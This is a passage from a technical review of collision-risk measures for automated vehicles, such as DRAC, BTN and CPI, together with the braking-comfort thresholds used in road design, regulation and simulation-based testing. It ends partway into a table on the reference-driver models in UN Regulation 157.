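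The formula is also too high if the lead vehicle stops before the speeds match, because it treats that vehicle as if it would then start reversing. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s². The formula gives 7.5 m/s². In fact the lead vehicle stops after 2.5 metres, which leaves the ego vehicle 22.5 metres, and it can stop in that distance at 5 m/s². When the lead vehicle stops first, the correct requirement is

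a_req = v² / (2(s + v_L² / (2a_L))).

Neither formula shows any danger in following closely at equal speeds until the lead vehicle starts to brake.

### Reaction time

DRAC also assumes that braking starts immediately. During a reaction time R the gap shrinks by Δv × R, so the car has less room in which to lose the same closing speed. The modified DRAC (MDRAC), which Kuang and colleagues introduced in 2015, is

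MDRAC = Δv / (2(TTC − R)).

With a reaction time R of 1 second, the required deceleration doubles in both examples, to 5 and 10 m/s², and 10 m/s² is more than a car can achieve on a dry road. If R is as long as TTC, the cars collide before braking starts and MDRAC is infinite.

Fazekas and colleagues assumed that both vehicles keep their current acceleration, instead of their current speed, until the driver reacts. Their measure is equivalent to calculating the gap and closing speed at the end of the reaction time and then applying the required-acceleration formula. Like Laughter's calculation, it can detect a follower that is slower than the vehicle ahead but accelerating towards it.

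The comparison of the measures used 20 minutes of video from a tunnel on the German A3 motorway. In that time, 1,290 vehicles passed through an 80-metre section. The analysis covered the middle of the section's three main lanes and counted any required deceleration above 3.4 m/s² as critical.

| Measure | Reaction time | Critical vehicle pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DRAC | none | 0 |
| MDRAC | 1.3 s | 0 |
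| MDRAC | 2.02 s | 1 |
| Constant-acceleration version | 1.3 s | 3 |
| Constant-acceleration version | 2.02 s | 4 |

Fazekas and colleagues conclude that their version is more sensitive and more realistic. It did flag more pairs, but the video showed that two of the four were lane changes in which the following driver had sensibly accelerated to overtake. With so few cases and no crashes, the test cannot show which measure is more accurate.

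### Safety margins and available grip

A driver who brakes at exactly DRAC ends up touching the vehicle ahead. The deceleration to safety time (DST), which Hupfer proposed in 1997, reserves a following distance of t_s seconds at the lead vehicle's speed:

DST = Δv² / (2(s − v_L × t_s)).

DST equals DRAC when t_s is zero. If the lead vehicle in the 20-metre example travels at 15 metres per second, a safety time of 0.5 seconds raises the required deceleration from 2.5 to 4 m/s², and a safety time of 1 second raises it to 10 m/s². At 1.4 seconds the formula fails, because the reserved distance of 21 metres exceeds the gap and makes the result negative. A high DST can therefore mean that a car is about to follow too closely, even when it could easily avoid a crash.

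None of these figures shows whether the car can brake that hard. *Required Longitudinal Acceleration* rates the measure's validity as high, but adds that it covers only braking and that interpreting it requires knowledge of the vehicle's capabilities. The brake threat number (BTN) includes that knowledge by dividing the required deceleration by the maximum available:

BTN = a_req / a_max.

If the BTN is 1 or above and the assumptions hold, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, though steering might. The car that needs 2.5 m/s² has a BTN of 0.32 on the dry road and 0.64 on the slippery one. An ADS that overestimates the grip will underestimate its BTN by the same factor.

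The following table applies the variants to both examples, with the lead vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second. The combined row uses the gap and closing speed after 0.5 seconds, then adds the lead vehicle's braking.

| Measure | Extra assumption | Closing at 10 m/s from 20 m | Closing at 20 m/s from 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAC | none | 2.5 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| MDRAC | reaction time 0.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |
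| DST | safety time 0.5 s | 4.0 m/s² | 6.2 m/s² |
| Required acceleration | lead vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |
| Combined | reaction time 0.5 s, lead vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² | 10.8 m/s² |
| BTN from DRAC | dry road | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| BTN from DRAC | slippery road | 0.64 | 1.28 |

If the vehicle ahead brakes moderately and the following vehicle starts braking half a second later, a situation with a deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) of 2.5 m/s² requires braking that uses nearly all the grip of a dry road.

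The crash potential index (CPI) allows for uncertainty about the available braking. It is the probability that the required deceleration exceeds the maximum available, calculated at each moment and averaged over the whole event. Suppose the maximum follows a normal distribution with a mean of 7.8 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². If a car needs to decelerate at 7.3 m/s² for 2 seconds, the probability is 31% throughout those 2 seconds. If the car needs almost no braking for the rest of a 10-second recording, its CPI is 0.06.

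Averaging makes CPI depend on the length of the recording. The same 2 seconds in a one-minute recording give a CPI of 0.01, so CPI values are comparable only between recordings cut in the same way. Some researchers replace the distribution with a fixed maximum and measure the share of time that the required deceleration exceeds it. The 10-second event then scores 0.2 with a maximum of 6 m/s² and zero with a maximum of 8.45 m/s². Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) use both values in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*.

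### Required and actual deceleration

Two cars are each 20 metres behind a lead vehicle and closing on it at 10 metres per second, so each must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to avoid a crash. The first brakes at 5 m/s² and still has 10 metres left when it matches the lead vehicle's speed. The second brakes at 2 m/s² and hits the lead vehicle at a relative speed of 16 km/h. Comparing only how hard the cars braked would make the first look more dangerous, even though it avoided the crash.

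For each braking event, *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* lists the vehicle's peak and mean deceleration separately from its DRAC when braking began, which indicates how critical the situation looked at that point. The timing matters because braking changes DRAC. It stays low throughout the event if the driver brakes early and rises if the driver waits. The highest DRAC in a recording therefore reflects both the original hazard and the driver's response to it.

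*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) compares DRAC and TTC with a learned measure that estimates the probability of a conflict. In one near-crash, only DRAC gave a warning. TTC never fell below 10.59 seconds, and the learned measure treated the conflict as already prevented by the ego vehicle's braking. A warning system can reasonably give no warning when the driver is already braking enough, but a tester looking for dangerous situations may still want to find that event.

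DRAC's success in that case also depended on a low alarm threshold. At a TTC of 10.59 seconds, even a closing speed of 30 metres per second gives a DRAC of only 1.4 m/s², using the formula with the factor of 2.

### Six measures on the same near misses

Lu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested DRAC against five other measures on recordings from the 100-Car study, which followed drivers in instrumented cars. They selected 85 rear-end events (84 near misses and one crash) in which the driver braked but did not steer. A clustering algorithm then sorted the events by how hard and how abruptly the driver braked, putting 28 in a high-risk group and 57 in a medium- or low-risk group.

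The other measures were TTC, PICUD and three less familiar ones:

- The single-step probabilistic driving risk field (S-PDRF) estimates the probability that the two vehicles will overlap at one future moment, given random changes in acceleration.
- The proactive fuzzy metric (PFS) assumes that the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can, and grades the gap between clearly safe and clearly unsafe.
- The critical fuzzy metric (CFS) grades the gap in the same way but assumes, as DRAC does, that the lead vehicle keeps its speed.

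Lu and colleagues set each measure's threshold so that the measure flagged all 28 high-risk events and as few other events as possible. PICUD has a fixed threshold of zero, so they adjusted its assumed braking rate instead. To test sensitivity to sensor errors, they added 2,310 sets of random errors to the measured closing speed and recorded the average change in the F1 score. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of high-risk events flagged.

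| Measure | Calibrated setting | Alarms in the 57 lower-risk events | Mean time from first alarm to end of event | Change in F1 with sensor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 4.5 s | 50 | 5.2 s | 0.019 |
| S-PDRF | 0.3 | 50 | 6.7 s | 0.004 |
| DRAC | 0.35 m/s² | 52 | 8.8 s | 0.016 |
| CFS | 0.01 | 53 | 10.9 s | 0.009 |
| PFS | 0.9 | 54 | 14.6 s | 0.006 |
| PICUD | braking at 3.4 m/s² | 55 | 14.0 s | 0.008 |

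DRAC ranked third for accuracy, fourth for early warning and fifth for resistance to sensor errors. It took 0.6 milliseconds to compute for all the events, compared with more than 3 seconds for S-PDRF.

An alarm that went off in every event would be correct 33% of the time, because 28 of the 85 events belong to the high-risk group. DRAC's alarms were correct only slightly more often, at 35%, as were those of TTC and S-PDRF, at 36%. With these settings, none of the six measures separated the groups well.

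DRAC's threshold was low because of a single event, in which two cars were travelling fast at almost the same speed. DRAC is close to zero in that situation, so only a very small threshold could catch the event. Lu and colleagues use the formula without the factor of 2, so their threshold of 0.35 m/s² corresponds to a required deceleration of 0.175 m/s². A car can slow down faster than that when the driver just lifts off the accelerator. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the results for DRAC and TTC depend almost entirely on the threshold.

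Unlike DRAC, PICUD works when both vehicles travel at the same speed, and its first alarm came about 5 seconds earlier than DRAC's. However, it also flagged all but two of the lower-risk events. Much of its lead time may come from flagging ordinary close following, since its alarm goes off whenever the gap would be too short if the lead vehicle braked hard.

Lu and colleagues defined risk by how the driver braked, so they tested whether each measure predicts actual deceleration, which can differ from the deceleration the situation required. The test also counts a warning in any of the 57 lower-risk events as a false alarm, although these events were still near misses and many drivers would welcome a warning.

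*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* uses near-crashes from the same 100-Car study and reports a much better result for DRAC. DRAC, TTC and the learned measure all gave correct warnings in 58 of 61 cases, which the paper attributes to the large number of rear-end conflicts in the data. It treats every near-crash as an event that deserves a warning, whereas Lu and colleagues use each measure to rank near misses by severity. DRAC seems much more reliable for detecting rear-end conflicts than for ranking their severity.

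### How far 33 metrics agree

Singh and colleagues, funded by the US road safety agency NHTSA, compared 33 metrics published between 1967 and 2022, using different parameter values to give 51 variants. The comparison covers one vehicle following another on a straight road, the situation DRAC was designed for.

The study used two datasets. One contains ordinary driving on German motorways, with no collisions. The other comes from NHTSA's closed-course tests of seven cars, six of which were commercially available models with driver assistance. It includes 1,366 encounters with a lead vehicle, 117 of which ended in a collision.

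Because the metrics have different units, Singh and colleagues compared their rankings. For pairs of moments from the data, they checked which moment was more dangerous according to each metric, or whether the two were equal. The agreement index of two metrics is the share of pairs that both rank the same way. For metrics that only classify moments as "safe" or "unsafe", it is the share of moments that both classify the same way. The index averaged 0.650 over all comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.262.

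| Type of metric | Motorway | Test track |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical value at each moment | 0.516 | 0.663 |
| "Safe" or "unsafe" at each moment | 0.734 | 0.924 |

An agreement of 0.516 is close to chance, because two unrelated metrics with no tied values would order half of all pairs the same way. The low agreement is partly due to how ties are counted. DRAC is zero whenever the ego vehicle is not closing in, so all those moments get the same danger rating. A metric based on the gap still ranks them, and each such pair counts as a disagreement. On the motorway, the ego vehicle was closing at more than 2 metres per second in only 10.9% of moments. The higher agreement on the test track suggests that metrics differ less when there is real danger to detect.

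Small differences in assumptions can still change the results. TTC and a modified version that includes the vehicles' current acceleration agreed on only 67% of pairs. DRAC, required acceleration and BTN followed similar curves in one test-track example, but the lead vehicle never braked at more than 1 m/s², so the term that separates DRAC from the other two was small.

Singh and colleagues also varied the parameters, using maximum decelerations for BTN from 3.2 m/s², for trucks on the motorway, to 9.82 m/s². The choice had little effect on the motorway results but a large effect on the test-track results. When every required deceleration is divided by the same maximum, changing that maximum changes which moments have a BTN above 1 but not the BTN ranking. A different maximum can, however, change the CPI ranking, because CPI counts how long the required deceleration exceeds the maximum.

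For a tester, the most serious discrepancy was in which car ranked worst. Five of the seven cars had enough data for a comparison. Car 7 had the most collisions per unit of distance, but car 5 spent the largest share of its time with a TTC below 3 seconds. Car 6 ranked worst under a statistical method that estimates the conditions in which a car stays safe. A tester can therefore change the ranking of cars by choosing a different metric. Singh and colleagues do not recommend any of the 33 metrics, and agreement between metrics does not prove that they are right.

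### Learned measures of collision risk

A formula such as DRAC applies the same rule in every setting. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, instead train a neural network on ordinary driving to learn how much space road users normally keep in a given situation. The situation, X, can include speeds, weather, lighting and the state of the road. The network needs no examples of crashes, because it measures risk by how unusually small the present spacing s is:

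M = log₁₀(ln 0.5 / ln P(S > s | X)).

P is the probability that the spacing S in a normal encounter of the same kind would be larger than s. The fraction inside the logarithm is the number of such encounters that would have an even chance of all having a spacing larger than s. If half of normal encounters have a larger spacing, the number is 1 and the score M is zero. If 999 in 1,000 do, the number is 693 and M is 2.8.

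Jiao and colleagues tested the method on 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,300 participants' vehicles. They compared it with four formulas that work in two dimensions, using the area under the precision-recall curve to measure accuracy. This area summarises what share of alarms are correct as the threshold changes to catch more events, and a perfect score is 1. A version trained on German motorway data scored 0.900, and the best formula scored 0.842. At its most accurate setting, the median warning came 2.6 seconds before the impact or closest approach.

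The advantage depends on the type of conflict. The next table compares the best formula in each category with a version of the learned measure that also uses the surroundings and the previous 2.5 seconds of movement.

| Type of conflict | Events | Learned measure | Best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,787 | 0.858 | 0.911 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 611 | 0.771 | 0.698 |
| Crossing or turning | 93 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
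| Merging | 29 | 0.863 | 0.783 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 31 | 0.852 | 0.733 |

The emergency index was the best formula for rear-end conflicts. Like DRAC, it measures how strong an evasive action the situation requires. The learned measure did better only when thresholds were strict enough to catch most events. When each method had to catch at least 90% of rear-end conflicts, 93% of the learned measure's alarms were correct, compared with 81% for the emergency index and 91% for a two-dimensional TTC. Jiao and colleagues did not test DRAC, but their results suggest that learning adds most in conflicts where a car-following formula does not apply.

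The way Jiao and colleagues prepared the test may favour the learned measure. The recordings did not identify which road user was involved in each conflict, so the researchers decided this by a vote among the methods under test, which included several versions of the learned measure and the four formulas. They kept only the 2,591 of 4,875 events with a clear winner, which excluded events that were difficult for most of the methods.

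Jiao and colleagues also added the ego vehicle's current acceleration to the network's inputs, but this mostly did not improve accuracy. This weakens the case for Laughter's measure, which relies on that acceleration to detect danger when vehicles are moving at the same speed. Both results could hold if acceleration matters mainly before a conflict develops, because Jiao and colleagues tested only on events that became crashes or near-crashes.

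Other researchers use DRAC as an input to a learned model. *HERMES* (2026) predicts conflicts at intersections with traffic lights. It calculates both TTC and DRAC for pairs of road users but gives only DRAC to the network, and it discards DRAC values above 10 m/s². Such values can come from tracking errors at very short distances, but they also occur just before a real collision. For a car closing at 20 metres per second, the formula with the factor of 2 gives a DRAC above that limit whenever the gap is less than 20 metres.

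## How a comfortable-deceleration threshold is chosen

Safety potential is the free distance ahead minus the stopping distance at comfortable braking, so it depends heavily on the braking rate a tester considers comfortable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs 100 metres to stop at 2 m/s², 59 metres at 3.4 m/s², 40 metres at 5 m/s² and 25 metres at 8 m/s². With 50 metres free, the scene is safe only at the two higher rates. Engineers have taken their values from sources including braking tests, passenger studies, traffic models and regulations.

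### Braking tests for road design

US highway engineers have to give drivers a clear view of the road for at least the distance they need to stop. The standard design manual, known as the Green Book, bases this distance on a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of 11.2 feet per second squared (3.4 m/s²). At 90 km/h the distance is 154 metres, including 92 metres of braking.

Both values come from tests by Fambro and colleagues, summarised in a National Academies review of highway research. More than 50 drivers performed about 3,000 braking manoeuvres on closed courses and open roads, in varied weather, with and without antilock brakes. In some cases, the drivers did not expect to have to brake. The deceleration of 3.4 m/s² was the 10th percentile, so about 90% of drivers braked harder. The reaction time was the 90th percentile.

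These tests measured how hard drivers braked, which can differ from how hard they would like to brake. *CE 551 Geometric Design of Roadways* (Lindgren, 2017), a set of lecture notes, also quotes the US design rule that drivers can easily keep control of the steering at 3.4 m/s². That supports the value as a rate most drivers can achieve safely, but it is little evidence of whether passengers find it comfortable.

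*Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) gives results from the same tests. On a dry, straight road, drivers braked on average at about 0.63 g (6.2 m/s²) for an unexpected object and 0.53 g (5.2 m/s²) for an expected one. If the stops for an unexpected object were normally distributed with the listed standard deviation of 0.08 g, their 10th percentile would be about 5.2 m/s². The design value is much lower, so it probably also reflects the less favourable test conditions.

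### Percentiles of naturalistic driving

The original tests date from the mid-1990s. Wood and Zhang (2021) point out in *Evaluating Relationships between Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Deceleration Rates, and Crash Outcomes* that the tests lacked real-world distractions. In *Acceleration, Deceleration, and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design of Highways*, Savolainen, Gates and colleagues (2024) therefore used data from SHRP2, a US study that recorded more than 3,400 drivers in their own vehicles. They proposed new design values as draft wording for the next Green Book.

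The 2025 presentation of this work covers 3,921 crashes and near-crashes. On rural or fast roads, the 10th percentile of deceleration was 3.6 m/s² and the mean was 6.2 m/s². On urban or slow roads, the figures were 4.6 and 6.9 m/s². Savolainen and colleagues propose replacing 3.4 m/s² with the two 10th percentiles and reducing the reaction time to 2.2 seconds. For an urban street with a design speed of 72 km/h, this would shorten the required sight distance from about 110 to 89 metres. The higher deceleration accounts for 15 metres of the reduction and the shorter reaction time for 6.

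These percentiles describe emergencies, and the way researchers selected the events may have raised the percentiles. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, explain that SHRP2 identified critical events partly through triggers such as strong deceleration. Drivers who noticed a hazard early and braked gently were therefore less likely to be included in the sample.

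Whether a figure is a peak or an average also matters, because the constant-braking formula needs an average over the whole stop, and a peak value would make the calculated distance too short. The presentation gives a mean of 0.63 g for the 1990s surprise tests in one table and 0.91 g (29.3 feet per second squared) in another, possibly because the first uses the average deceleration over each stop and the second uses each stop's peak.

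The design rule combines a slow reaction with weak braking, which also makes it more cautious than either percentile suggests. According to the presentation, only 3.2% of drivers in the SHRP2 events would need more than the current design distance at 60 mph (97 km/h). A tester who adopts both values therefore allows for a much rarer driver than the "one in ten" used to set each value.

Ordinary driving gives lower values than near-crashes do. The National Academies review describes an Italian study by Cafiso and colleagues in which drivers of an instrumented car on a set route reached decelerations of about 2 m/s² when braking lightly before sharp curves. Engineers generally assumed 0.80 to 0.85 m/s² when predicting speeds along a road. A threshold of 2 m/s² would describe routine slowing better than one taken from near-crashes, but it would classify many manageable situations as unsafe.

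### What passengers tolerate

Passenger tests measure comfort more directly. In *Development of Smartphone Application for Evaluation of Passenger Comfort* (2019), a driver drove the same stretch of road at different speeds while five passengers marked when the acceleration became uncomfortable. The passengers' limits differed. The developers argued for using the lower ones and chose 5 m/s² for acceleration along the road and 0.75 m/s² for sideways acceleration.

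Five passengers are too few to set a general threshold. Even if they were a random sample and the developers had set the threshold at exactly the lowest answer, the next passenger would have a one-in-six chance of being less tolerant than all five. The value of 5 m/s² is also far above the values for public transport. Hoberock's 1977 survey of comfort studies found that most put the acceptable range for steady, non-emergency acceleration at about 1.1 to 1.5 m/s².

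A threshold chosen for a car with belted passengers would be too high for a bus with people standing, because a standing passenger can lose balance at a deceleration that a seated passenger barely notices. Suppose someone faces forwards without holding on, with their centre of mass 1 metre above the floor and 12 centimetres behind the front of their feet. They start to topple when deceleration exceeds 0.12g, or about 1.2 m/s², unless they take a step. If the coefficient of friction between a seated passenger and the seat is 0.4, the passenger starts to slide at about 3.9 m/s², and a seat belt can hold them beyond that.

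In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler (2026) uses different limits for different driving styles. The public-transport limits are the strictest, followed by the "normal" and "aggressive" ones. Each style allows stronger braking than forward acceleration, because people tolerate braking better. Rothenhäusler also checks comfort using the vehicle's actual change in speed, since its acceleration may differ from what the software commands.

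### Jerk

Comfort also depends on how suddenly braking begins. This is measured as jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed (m/s³). *Development of a Connected and Automated Vehicle Longitudinal Control Model* (2020) treats jerk up to 1 m/s³ as comfortable and up to 2 m/s³ as acceptable. These limits come from earlier work, so although the paper's simulated vehicles stayed below 1 m/s³, this does not show how real passengers would feel.

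A jerk limit can lengthen the stopping distance. A car braking at 3.4 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 59 metres if it reaches that deceleration at once. With a jerk limit of 2 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.7 seconds to build up, which adds about 17 metres. A limit of 1 m/s³ doubles the build-up time and adds about 32 metres. A tester who assumes comfortable deceleration but ignores jerk can therefore overestimate the safety potential of a car that always brakes smoothly.

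*Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) uses the same two limits but labels any jerk beyond 2 m/s³ "unsafe". Jerk above that limit is uncomfortable but not necessarily dangerous. A driver braking for a pedestrian may exceed it because increasing the deceleration more slowly would cause a collision.

### Car-following models and cruise control

Traffic simulations use a comfortable deceleration to make cars slow down realistically behind one another. The usual example value in the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in 2000, is 1.67 m/s². The modellers chose it to produce realistic traffic, so it does not represent a percentile of passengers' tolerance.

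The model can brake much harder than this. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle, the main part of its braking is approximately

a_brake = a_req² / b,

where a_req is the constant deceleration needed to stop in time and b is the comfortable deceleration. If the car needs exactly 1.67 m/s², it brakes at that rate. With 50 metres free at 20 metres per second, it needs 4 m/s², and the model requests about 9.6 m/s². This exceeds the grip of a typical dry road, so a simulation should also include a physical braking limit. The comfortable value is a target that the simulated driver tries to return to by braking harder early on.

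Gipps's 1981 car-following model sets the hardest braking each simulated driver is willing to use. He set this limit at twice the driver's preferred acceleration, which averaged 1.7 m/s² in his example, so the average limit is 3.4 m/s². This is the same as the US road-design value, although he derived it differently.

*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses limits of 4 m/s² for braking and 2 m/s² for acceleration. The controller learns by trial and error from a score that includes comfort penalties for acceleration and jerk. The penalty is larger for speeding up than for slowing down. Earlier controllers of this kind used equal limits, but drivers respond more strongly when the gap ahead shrinks than when it grows.

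Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed or following distance while the driver supervises. The international standard ISO 15622 limits its automatic braking to an average of 3.5 m/s² over 2 seconds at speeds above 20 m/s, and to 5 m/s² below 5 m/s. The corresponding limits on average jerk over 1 second are 2.5 and 5 m/s³. These limits apply to a system whose driver can brake harder at any time, whereas an ADS without an attentive driver has to provide that emergency braking itself.

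### The 5 m/s² line in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets approval requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways while a person remains available to take over. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) gives these systems' maximum speed as 130 km/h. The regulation classifies any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, which the system should use only when a collision is imminent.

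The 5 m/s² line is a legal classification of braking, and the regulation does not present it as a percentile of drivers or passengers. It also does not cap what the vehicle may do in an emergency. For a vehicle that cuts in at a lower, constant speed, the regulation requires the ADS to avoid a collision if

TTC > Δv / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough. Here Δv is the closing speed in metres per second. This is the same as requiring the ADS to handle any cut-in that needs less than 6 m/s² of braking after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the ADS has to avoid the collision if TTC is above 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres.

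The same regulation uses 5 m/s² to separate emergency from ordinary braking and 6 m/s² to decide which cut-ins the system must handle. If it used 5 m/s² for both, the system would no longer have to avoid some collisions that the regulation now treats as avoidable.

### Thresholds that flag danger

*Required Longitudinal Acceleration* lists other thresholds, which apply to the deceleration a situation requires. Huber and colleagues use 3.4 m/s² to classify scenarios as critical, while Benmimoun and colleagues use 4 to 8 m/s², depending on speed, to find incidents in recordings. Stellet and colleagues use 6 m/s² for automatic emergency braking, which intervenes when a crash is close. Jeppsson and colleagues use the friction limit.

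| Deceleration | Use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.5 m/s² | comfort in public transport | survey of passenger studies |
| 1.67 m/s² | Intelligent Driver Model | example value for traffic simulation |
| 3.4 m/s² | US road design | 10th percentile of braking tests |
| 3.4 m/s² | classifying critical scenarios | chosen threshold for required braking |
| 3.5 m/s² | adaptive cruise control above 72 km/h | limit on the average over 2 seconds |
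| 3.6 or 4.6 m/s² | proposed US road design | 10th percentiles of crashes and near-crashes |
| 4–8 m/s² | incident detection | speed-dependent threshold |
| 5 m/s² | start of an emergency manoeuvre | UN Regulation 157 |
| 6 m/s² | automatic emergency braking | intervention threshold |
| about 7.8 m/s² | limit on a dry road | friction coefficient of 0.8 |
| about 3.9 m/s² | limit on a slippery wet road | friction coefficient of 0.4 |

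A car travelling at 20 metres per second with 50 metres of free road ahead must decelerate at 4 m/s² to stop in that distance. This deceleration is above the 3.4 m/s² threshold for a critical scenario but below the 6 m/s² threshold for emergency braking. A fixed threshold classifies the situation the same way on a dry road as on a slippery road where the car cannot stop in time.

Road designers use 3.4 m/s² as a deceleration that most drivers can exceed, so the stopping distances they calculate from it are generous. In scenario classification, the same value marks the point at which the required braking begins to look dangerous. Testers who cite it should specify which use they mean.

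### Hard braking as a test oracle

Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) use a comfort threshold as a test oracle in *SCENORITA*. Their program, scenoRITA, searches for simulated traffic scenarios that cause problems in Apollo. A run fails the hard-braking oracle if Apollo decelerates at more than 4 m/s² at any moment, a threshold taken from grading rules by Apollo's developers.

Four other oracles cover collisions, speeding, unsafe lane changes and fast acceleration. scenoRITA searches for hard braking by favouring scenarios in which Apollo decelerates most strongly. It varies the number of road users and their size, speed and route. It then groups similar failures so that repeats do not inflate the count.

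In 20 runs, five on each of four maps, scenoRITA reported 1,514 cases of hard braking, which it reduced to 240 unique violations. It found 1,146 unique violations of all kinds, including 62 collisions. On the San Francisco map, scenoRITA found 120 unique hard-braking violations, while AV-Fuzzer, which searches for collisions, found four in five 12-hour runs. The comfort objective in scenoRITA's search probably contributed to this difference, but scenoRITA also generated about nine times as many scenarios per hour and could vary them more freely.

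The collision oracle excludes crashes in which another vehicle hits Apollo from behind or is changing lanes at the time. The hard-braking oracle has no such exception. If a car cuts in and Apollo has to brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a collision, Apollo passes the collision test and fails the comfort test. Huai and colleagues classify hard braking as a comfort violation, so this result fits their method, but counting it as a safety failure would be misleading.

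One of the collisions Huai and colleagues describe shows the opposite problem. Apollo was travelling at 8.33 m/s, 7.07 m behind a vehicle travelling at 3.3 m/s, and wrongly predicted that the vehicle would leave the road. They say that Apollo needed to brake at 4.92 m/s² to avoid the collision, but that is the rate for stopping completely within the gap. Because the other vehicle kept moving, Apollo only needed to slow to its speed, which required about 1.8 m/s². Comfortable braking would have been enough if Apollo had predicted the vehicle's path correctly and braked at once.

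The comfort result also reflects only planned braking, because the simulator places the car wherever Apollo's planning software intends it to be, without simulating the brakes and tyres. A real car might brake more or less smoothly, so a tester would need its actual deceleration to judge passenger comfort, as Rothenhäusler recommends.

### Hard braking as a search guide

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tests driving software in the CARLA simulator and uses hard braking only to guide its search for more serious failures. A run fails only if the car collides, violates a traffic rule or remains stationary for too long.

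For runs that pass, DriveFuzz calculates

score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c / d_min).

The variable d_min is the minimum distance to another road user, and c is an adjustable weight. A car oversteers when it turns more than the steering input should produce, and understeers when it turns less. In each cycle, DriveFuzz adds a road user or a slippery patch, tries several variations, and builds on the one with the lowest score.

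Kim and colleagues count braking as hard at 0.6 g (5.9 m/s²) or more. A car braking at 0.6 g stops from 60 mph in 4.6 seconds. They chose the upper end of the 0.4 to 0.6 g range that NHTSA had used, although other studies favoured 0.5 g. They also note that insurers use counts of hard braking to judge driving.

DriveFuzz counts every simulation frame in which deceleration exceeds the threshold, so a long stop contributes more than a brief touch of the brakes. At 20 frames per second, 2 seconds of hard braking would lower the score by 40 points. A near miss at half a metre would lower it by 2c, where c is the weight on near misses. Unless c is large, the search may select a run in which the car brakes hard but keeps its distance over one in which it barely brakes and narrowly misses someone.

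DriveFuzz found 33 previously unknown bugs: 17 in the Autoware driving software, 13 in CARLA's own driving agent and 3 in the simulator. These results show that the complete search method works, but they do not establish that 0.6 g is the best threshold, because hard braking is only one part of the score.

### When gentle braking causes a crash

A comfort limit becomes dangerous if the ADS can never brake harder than that limit. With braking capped at 3.4 m/s², the car travelling at 20 metres per second with 50 metres free hits the obstacle at 28 km/h. With a cap of 2 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 51 km/h.

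The case for a comfort limit is that a car that plans to brake gently keeps stronger braking in reserve. A car travelling at 20 m/s that plans to brake at 3.4 m/s² should begin 59 metres before the obstacle. On a dry road, it could wait another 33 metres, or 1.7 seconds, and still stop in time by braking at the friction limit. On the slippery road, it could wait only about 7.5 metres, or 0.4 seconds. On ice, it could not reach even the planned 3.4 m/s².

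This argument works only if the software can exceed the comfort limit when the original plan fails. In the 2025 traffic-light controller, comfort is part of a score, so the software can trade it against other objectives. The penalty for a collision then has to outweigh any gain in comfort. Rothenhäusler instead restricts the actions available to a learned driving policy. With a fixed restriction, the designer would need a separate way to allow emergency braking.

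Braking harder can also cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 metres per second, and the following driver takes 1 second to react before braking at 5 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the following car stops 10 metres behind it. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the following car hits it. Hard braking is worth this risk when there is a real obstacle ahead, but less so when the software has detected one by mistake.

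Requirements can conflict even in well-designed software. Huai and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues, who argue that unexpected events may force an ADS to break one requirement to meet another. Testers can allow for this by recording comfort and collision results separately.

### The regulation's reference drivers

UN Regulation 157 contains two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver. Regulators can use them as guidance on which motorway collisions are preventable, and therefore which ones an automated driving system should avoid. Both models respond only by braking, and they differ mainly in when and how hard they brake.

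The first model does not respond to small sideways movements by a car in the next lane. Once that car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the model allows 0.4 seconds for risk perception and another 0.75 seconds before braking begins. It brakes only if TTC is below 2 seconds. Deceleration then rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds, a jerk of about 12.65 m/s³. According to Olleja and colleagues, the regulation gives no sources or reasons for these values, although a document by the Japanese car industry association provides some background.

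The second model predicts whether the other car will enter its path and adjusts its braking to the danger. It can brake at up to 4 m/s², defined as comfortable, when the situation calls for caution, and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent. The jerk is the same as in the first model.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on real cut-ins from SHRP2. They began with 685 events, reviewed 209 and used 38 near-crashes. They excluded events in which the driver was distracted or avoided the other car by steering. For each remaining event, they reconstructed both vehicles' movements from video, radar and speed data. They then removed the driver's braking, kept the ego vehicle at constant speed, and used each model to determine when to brake. The other car always followed its original path.

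| Reference driver | Highest deceleration | Average start of braking, compared with the real driver | Crashes in 38 events |
|---|---|---|---|
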